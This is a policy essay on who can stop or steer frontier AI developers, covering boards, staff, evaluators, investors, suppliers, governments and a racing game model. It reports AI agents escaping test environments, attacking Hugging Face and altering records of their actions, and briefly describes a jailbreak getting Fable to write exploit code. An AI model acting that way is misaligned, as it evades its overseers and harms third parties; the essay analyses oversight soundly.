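The committee has the right to reject a model, which would disrupt the company much less than replacing its leaders. But it depends largely on the company to tell it about problems, and its independence is weakened because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added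 Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He joined the committee and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

### Five days in November 2023

The best-known attempt to use a board's authority over an AI company came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

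The board had the right to do it. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time, OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. Its six members were Altman, two other co-founders and three independent directors. This structure was meant to let OpenAI resist investors who might prefer a quick profit to safe AI.

At first the directors also had the means, and they appointed one interim chief executive and then another. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board could not accept that loss if it wanted a working company. Directors willing to let OpenAI collapse could have held out, but the employees would probably have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft. The board's lever therefore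 failed the fourth test and would probably have failed the fifth.

Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't quite describe this failure. The directors made their own decision and other people reversed it, whereas in the model they would have approved someone else's proposal because they knew too little. Information still mattered, because the directors told staff and investors very little about their reasons, which made it easy to side with Altman.

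The case is also a poor guide to what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. A later independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. If the directors had shown the staff evidence that a model was dangerous, some of the 700 might not have signed. A board can also delay a release without removing a popular boss. The Foundation's present committee may therefore succeed where the 2023 board failed, though staff and investors could still object if a long delay threatened the value of their shares.

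### Staff

The employees won in 2023 because they were nearly unanimous, had somewhere else to go and made a simple demand. An employee worried about safety usually has none of those advantages.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from September, describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They warned that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

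The two employees identified the weakness in time for OpenAI to act on it. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to notice it before 19 July. The employees could only warn people who were free to disregard them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same story.

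Employees with no authority can also force a company to disclose an incident by telling outsiders what they know. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that some staff had known about it for weeks. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, based partly on accounts from unnamed employees.

Employees who share safety concerns outside the company can face serious consequences. Constantin writes that three safety researchers reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. Altman declined to comment on the case but said the company expects confidentiality. That expectation is reasonable, since a leak could also reveal an unpatched security flaw or help a competitor. But it may also limit what the people who know most about a danger can say about it.

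Workers who act together each take less risk and are harder for a company to ignore. But in July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government for help with a slowdown, which suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down on their own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some outsiders have been able to see much of what staff see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

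Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power. A bank examiner reports to an agency that can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. If METR's staff find that a model is escaping its tests, they can tell Anthropic's managers and, later, the public, but they can't stop the tests.

They could still make other people's influence more effective. Suppose their reports raised the board's chance of understanding a plan from 20% to 60%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board would then make its own choice 60% of the time, and the executive would decide 36% of the time, down from 72%. Redactions in the published version need not prevent this, because directors can read the full report. But someone has to send it to them, and they have to read it before the release.

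### Investors

Investors have little voting power at Anthropic. The company warns in its filing that ordinary public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold nonvoting shares. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

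Selling the shares also doesn't take money away from the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that when the price moved up and down on the second day of trading, investors were only trading with each other. Anthropic kept the roughly $117 billion it had raised. A long fall in the price would hurt the company by making its next round of fundraising more expensive and its employees' shares less attractive.

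The stronger lever is money that a company still needs. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares in November, which, by Zinner's account, left another $10 billion that Anthropic could request if it met certain conditions. Such terms steer a company towards sales. A developer that held back a profitable model for safety reasons would give up some revenue, and might also miss a target and lose the funding.

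How much a company needs its investors' goodwill depends on its cash. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Both can be right, because its large expenses are still to come.

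### Cloud providers and chip makers

AI developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which they mostly rent. A cloud provider that wanted to stop a developer could switch off the developer's rented machines within hours. No other outside company could act so fast, and the developer would struggle to replace that much capacity at short notice.

Whether a provider may cut off a developer depends on its contracts and on what it knows. It can see how much computing a customer uses, but not necessarily whether the customer is training a hacking agent or a translation tool. Cutting off a developer can also harm the provider. Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, so cutting Anthropic off would damage Google's investment and look like an attack on a rival. A developer can also protect itself against being cut off by using several providers, as Anthropic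 does with Amazon and Google.

Further up the supply chain, there are fewer companies and fewer substitutes. Nvidia designs many of the chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If ASML stopped selling these machines, no rival could supply replacements for years.

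Withholding supplies is strong on the fifth test, but it is slow and imprecise. If ASML doesn't deliver a machine this year, fewer chips will be made later, but existing chips will keep working. The shortage would also hurt makers of phones and laptops, and ASML couldn't use it to demand better monitoring of one test in San Francisco. ASML would also give up its main source of growth to prevent a harm it knows about only from the news. In practice, governments have had more reason than the manufacturers to restrict these supplies, and have done so through export controls.

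### How Anthropic's contracts bind Anthropic

Contracts with suppliers also limit what a developer's own leaders can do. Anthropic's October filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). The company's future spending commitments, including leases, total about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure, according to a filing of 2 November (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

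Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. That rate comes to about $67 billion a year, so the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. The $131 billion it already had and the $117 billion from the share sale would together cover a little over a quarter of them. The company can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or it borrows the money.

If the bills were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $89.5 billion a year. Anthropic's leaders would have the authority to withdraw its best model for one of those years, but the company would still owe rent on its computers while earning much less from them. A pause that would somewhat reduce a smaller company's sales might leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers.

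Borrowing can postpone the problem but makes it larger. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it up to $42 billion to help pay for the equipment. Rijo reports that the loans carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion on those terms and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion (10 × 1.09⁵).

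In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It now sells to Anthropic, may lend to it and owns a small part of it, so it gains in three ways if Anthropic grows. Broadcom therefore has unusually strong influence over the company but very little reason to use it to push for a slowdown.

Anthropic can still choose what to do with the computers under these commitments. It could stop training more capable models and use the same chips to serve customers or study safety. It might also sublet some capacity or renegotiate, as companies in trouble often do. So its leaders can still change course, but they have made some choices much more expensive than others. They are in a similar position to the company Chin and colleagues describe, which keeps its old goals because replacing the system it bought to pursue them would cost too much.

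The table below applies the five tests to OpenAI and Anthropic as of December 2026. The entries are judgements, and a new contract or change of leadership could alter several of them.

| Party | Knows in time? | Has the right? | Has the means? | Can bear the cost? | Will the effect last? | Can it stop or steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Usually, if staff tell them and they listen | Yes | Yes | Yes for a delay, doubtful for a long halt | Inside the company; rivals may carry on | Both |
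| Anthropic's founders, as voters | Yes, while they work there | On general shareholder matters | Yes, while most of them agree | Yes | Until too few of them remain | Steer, but they can't elect most directors |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Only if the company informs them | Yes, including the right to halt a release | Yes, if executives obey | Probably for one release; the 2023 board could not for a dismissal | Inside the company, unless staff and investors revolt | Stop; steer through its choice of directors |
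| Anthropic's Trust | It gets notice of some actions | To elect and remove most directors | Indirect and slow | Probably | Perhaps not against founders and employees together | Steer slowly |
| A single employee | Often before anyone else | No | Can warn, resign or go public | At great personal cost | Seldom, unless the news gets out | Rarely either |
| Staff acting together | Often | Only on a few matters at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if they can find other jobs | Yes, as in 2023 | Stop; steer if the demand is simple |
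| Embedded evaluators | Often, within their agreed access | To publish, with limits | No veto | They risk losing access | Only if others act on their findings | Neither by themselves |
| Investors | Seldom | Very few votes that count at Anthropic | Can withhold new money | The large ones can | Until the company finds other money | Steer, mostly towards revenue |
| Cloud providers | Seldom | Depends on the contract | Yes, within hours | At the price of rent and often of their own stake | Until the developer finds other capacity | Stop |
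| Makers of advanced chips and chip-making machines | Hardly ever | Depends on contracts and the law | Yes, but slowly | At a very large loss | For years, though existing chips keep working | Stop growth, but not existing models |

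## What governments, courts and voters can make developers do

Suppliers and investors usually lose money if they stop a developer, but a government can order it to stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the company switched off its two most capable models for every customer the same day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

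### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find weaknesses before attackers did. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

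Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. By 12:25 a.m., *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported that both were off, though older models stayed available.

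On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Governments use export controls to keep weapons, and civilian technology with military uses, away from foreign adversaries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of a 2018 law that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence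 services of countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

Export controls are hard to apply to people who use Fable over the internet, because they receive only its answers while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

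Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to Fable with access to ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the programmer's code from it. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. But by the software rule's reasoning, the possibility of copying isn't enough to make access an export.

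The law scholar Alan Rozenshtein takes the order's legal basis more seriously. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify withholding dangerous answers, and harmless ones, such as recipes and school essays, only if Anthropic's safeguards could not tell the two apart. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

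No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick what his evidence was, what criteria he would use to lift the order, and who in the administration could decide to restore access, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

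### Security policy or punishment

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as a way to make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the jailbreak revealed were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of those it tried could write the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow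 jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they show what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable, not the most that anyone could have obtained. An official who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards might reasonably want to know how large it was before leaving the model on sale. But the official would then have reason to ask the same about other companies' models, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

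Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon since the winter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether he was watching a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

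The strongest evidence that the government was not only punishing Anthropic is that in the same month it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which may be why it was treated more harshly. Lutnick also lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. The security concern was probably genuine, but it doesn't easily explain why the order also covered Mythos, which trusted organisations were using for defence, or why it gave Anthropic no written account of the problem. Hostility to the company may have made officials less careful about the order's scope and about explaining it.

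### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. It also offered to work on a common, voluntary industry standard.

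Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. After June, the scheme was less voluntary in practice. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government would get the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

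The episode shows that someone outside a frontier developer can stop its best model within hours, provided the developer runs the model on computers it owns or rents and obeys the law. The threat to keep Fable off the market also steered Anthropic, because the demand was simple and officials could test whether the company had met it.

But the order was poorly matched to the danger. Although it was aimed at foreigners, it took the models away from Americans. For two weeks, hospitals, banks or power companies that might have used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems could not, while attackers could still use other models that reproduced the Amazon demonstration. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick had the authority and the means to stop Fable, but no published standard for when to stop it or let it return.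 Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process, but nobody had created one.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

In June the government wanted stronger safeguards, though earlier in the year it had wanted Anthropic to remove some. That earlier dispute went to court, so the facts are unusually well documented. Most come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

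US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

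On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the administration issued two formal designations under separate laws, one for the whole government and one for the Pentagon alone (Breaking Defense, 2026).

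In a democracy, elected leaders decide how the armed forces operate, and Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its payroll.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

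A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Earlier in the case, the court had said that judges should be reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws, but their views of the government's case are hard to reconcile. Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

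The government could therefore exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work, but it did not get the company to drop its two limits. The dispute also suggests that more state power over developers may not lead to more caution, because a government that can order a developer to add a safeguard may also be able to order it to remove one. The courts only partly restrained the government in this case.

### What the European Commission can order

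The European Union has the kind of written process that was missing in June. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The "digital omnibus", amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

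The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum would be roughly $2 billion.

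These powers are stronger than the voluntary Code of Practice might suggest, because the Act binds even Meta, which declined to sign the Code. The Act also sets out what the Commission must establish before it interferes, so a developer has more protection against an arbitrary order than Anthropic had. This makes enforcement slower, because officials have to request information, study it and usually talk to the company, while a newly released model may reach millions of people on its first day. The company could also keep training a model in California after it was withdrawn from the European market.

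### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

Several laws require developers to report incidents, because a regulator can't act on one it doesn't know about. No major reporting law clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face, though it seems an obvious case for reporting.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Two of the four kinds of incident it recognises, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, must involve death or injury. Neither applies to what happened in July, because nobody was hurt.

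Another kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The July attack fits that description, but its known damage was far below the law's threshold. A lawyer could argue that the size of the risk matters rather than the harm done, but it would be difficult to show that this attack could have caused so much damage.

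The remaining kind, which fits most closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did alter records of their actions, and they did so in a test of their hacking ability, which wasn't designed to provoke deception. But Greenblatt found few signs that they meant to deceive people. OpenAI could have reasonably argued either that the agents' behavior met this definition or that it didn't.

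New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 might have applied better to the July attack, because it covered models acting without a user's request if that was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | In force | Deadline for a report | Did it cover the July attack? |
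|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Arguably, as deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Unclear |

The answer under European law is unclear for two reasons. The Act requires serious harm, for example to property or critical infrastructure, although the Code mentions cyberattacks. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the July activity came from an internal model.

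A report might not have changed much, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. California also exempts these reports from its public-records law, so citizens could not have read one. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The larger gap is the lack of a duty to report near misses before an attack. OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in May, and such a duty would have given somebody outside the company a chance to ask why the test was continuing.

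### California's lawsuit

A court can hold a developer responsible even if no reporting rule applied. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The outcome may depend on what counts as "foreseeable". The employees' warnings about monitoring and the escapes in May support the state's case, while the agents' unexpected cooperation helps OpenAI. A lawsuit can also reveal internal emails that the company would not publish voluntarily, and these may be as useful to regulators as any damages.

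California sued four months after the attack, and a trial may be years away, so the suit will not bring quick control. By the time of a trial, OpenAI will have replaced the models and probably the safeguards too. The suit is more likely to change what developers do in advance, if they expect to pay for harm they could have prevented. Marcus thought that only such liability would slow the industry down. Whether he is right depends on how the payments compare with the profits from moving fast.

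### China's controls on its own developers

China's government intervenes before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Its service must also uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can suspend its service.

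This gives the state more routine control over developers than Washington had in June, because it can keep a chatbot offline without inventing a legal theory about exports. But the rules mostly cover what a service tells the public. They exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a private test of hacking agents like OpenAI's, though other laws might.

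### Three proposals in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main additional power | Main limit |
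|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | None as strong as the others' | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | An advanced model needs approval before release | The regulator has to judge every such model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions that affect third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

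When officials are slow or unsure, a model stays on the market if the government has to block it, but stays off if the developer has to wait for approval. Because Schiff's bill requires approval, the regulator wouldn't need to act as quickly but would need more staff, and a hostile administration could more easily hold up a company it dislikes.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to letting the government steer AI developers. Its evaluators would resemble the METR staff inside Anthropic, but they would work for a government that could act on their findings. It is also the only one that would let the government require limits on the pace of AI progress. Even if Congress passed it in spring 2027, most of it would not take effect before autumn 2028.

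### What voters can do

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. These results make strong legislation more likely, and they are some evidence that the companies cannot simply buy the outcome they want.

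A voter's influence still has to pass through several steps. Voters choose a representative for many reasons, and AI may not be near the top of the list. Congress then has to agree on a bill, Trump has to sign it or two-thirds of both houses have to override his veto, and a new agency has to hire people who understand the models. Even if this process works as the Constitution intends, it could take longer than the life of several models.

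Local votes are more direct. The same day, voters in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

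These votes give a town reliable control over whether a noisy building goes up on its land. They probably won't slow AI down, if that was the town's aim, because the developer can build in the next county or another country. Many such votes together could make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would slow the whole industry's growth, but they still wouldn't give anyone a say in how a company tests its agents or when it releases a model.

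### Where these powers run out

A government has the most power to stop a model when the company behind it has offices, staff and customers in that government's country. The United States has little direct authority over Chinese developers, so it tries to reach them through the chips they use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China, even if the data centre is elsewhere (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule avoids part of the legal problem that arose in June because it controls hardware rather than treating every remote use as an export. But like any limit on chip supplies, it works slowly and imprecisely.

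Governments also depend on the companies for much of what they know. In June officials acted after a report by researchers at Amazon, and Anthropic then helped them review the evidence and built the remedy. The Commerce Department does have its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, which makes it harder to understand why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown. These testers are little help if the officials who sign the orders don't consult them first, or don't show that they did.

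Secrecy then makes it hard for anyone else to correct a mistake. The June letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Customers who had built their businesses on Fable could not tell what would bring it back, and members of Congress had to ask which law the department was using. Some secrecy is justified because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, but the government can withhold those details and still disclose its legal grounds and the standard a developer has to meet.

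No order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic said the models that could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. Lutnick could cut off every customer's access to Fable in an evening, but he could not remove copies of a Chinese model from other people's computers.

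## Whether competition leaves anyone able to steer

When the Commerce Department took Fable off the market in June, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling and improving their own models. Every developer knows that its rivals may carry on if it stops. The strongest version of the steering claim builds on this, holding that the pace of AI development would be out of control even if every AI system obeyed its developer perfectly. According to this argument, each developer would prefer a slower pace, but none can slow down alone without falling behind, so they all go faster than any of them wants.

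People make the same argument about countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

The argument depends on two premises: everyone would rather go slower, and anyone who slowed down alone would lose too much by it. We can work out what follows from them with a simple game.

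### Why both developers race

Suppose two developers must each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers show how good each result is for one developer, and the same numbers apply to its rival with the roles reversed.

| The developer's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026.

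Even if the two chief executives promised each other to slow down, each would still do better by breaking the promise, whether or not the other kept it.

Now suppose that inspectors can tell who is racing, and that a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that does. If the rival slows down, a developer gets 4 − 2 = 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it gets 2 − 2 = 0 by racing and 1 by slowing. Slowing is better in both cases, so both developers slow down and neither incurs the penalty.

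Without a penalty, a developer gains 1 point by racing, whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must be more than 1 point to deter it. A 2-point penalty is therefore enough only if inspectors catch more than half of the developers that race. If they caught only a quarter, the penalty would have to be more than 4 points.

### When assurance is enough

In this first game, racing alone is the best result a developer can get. But a developer that races may lose control of its own agents, and that would endanger its staff along with everyone else. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and the other values stay the same.

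| The developer's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 2 | 2 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever its rival does, so neither wants to race alone or slow down alone. Both can slow without any penalty for racing, as long as each is confident enough that the other will slow too. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing yields 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, while racing always yields 2. So it should slow if p is more than one half.

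With more developers, that confidence is harder to reach. Suppose there are six, and a developer that slows gets 3 if all the others slow too, but 1 if any of them races. If it gave each of its five rivals an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance of all five slowing would be only about 33% (0.8⁵), so it would race. To slow, it would need to be about 87% sure of each rival.

One developer that judges the payoffs differently can also lead the others to race. If it believes that racing alone is worth 4, it will race whatever the others do. A rival that knows this will race too, even if it considers racing dangerous.

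### Which game the developers are in

Some of the danger does fall on the company that races. Axios reports that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and California is now suing the company. Rivals might also lose little by slowing together. Amodei thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A developer that shares this view is closer to the second game.

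But in a worse accident, most of the harm would fall on other people, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an agent had disabled. A developer that counts only its own losses could still find racing worthwhile, and the prize for winning is enormous. Legal liability would make the developer pay for more of the harm, and so move it towards the second game. Musk's reported argument that his company must build uncontrollable AI before others do fits the first game.

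Developers are probably in different games, so even those that would gladly slow down together have reason to fear that others won't. Assurance that the others will slow down may be enough for two cautious companies, but it is unlikely to be enough for the whole industry. A penalty would be needed mainly to deter companies that would otherwise race, though it would also reassure the rest.

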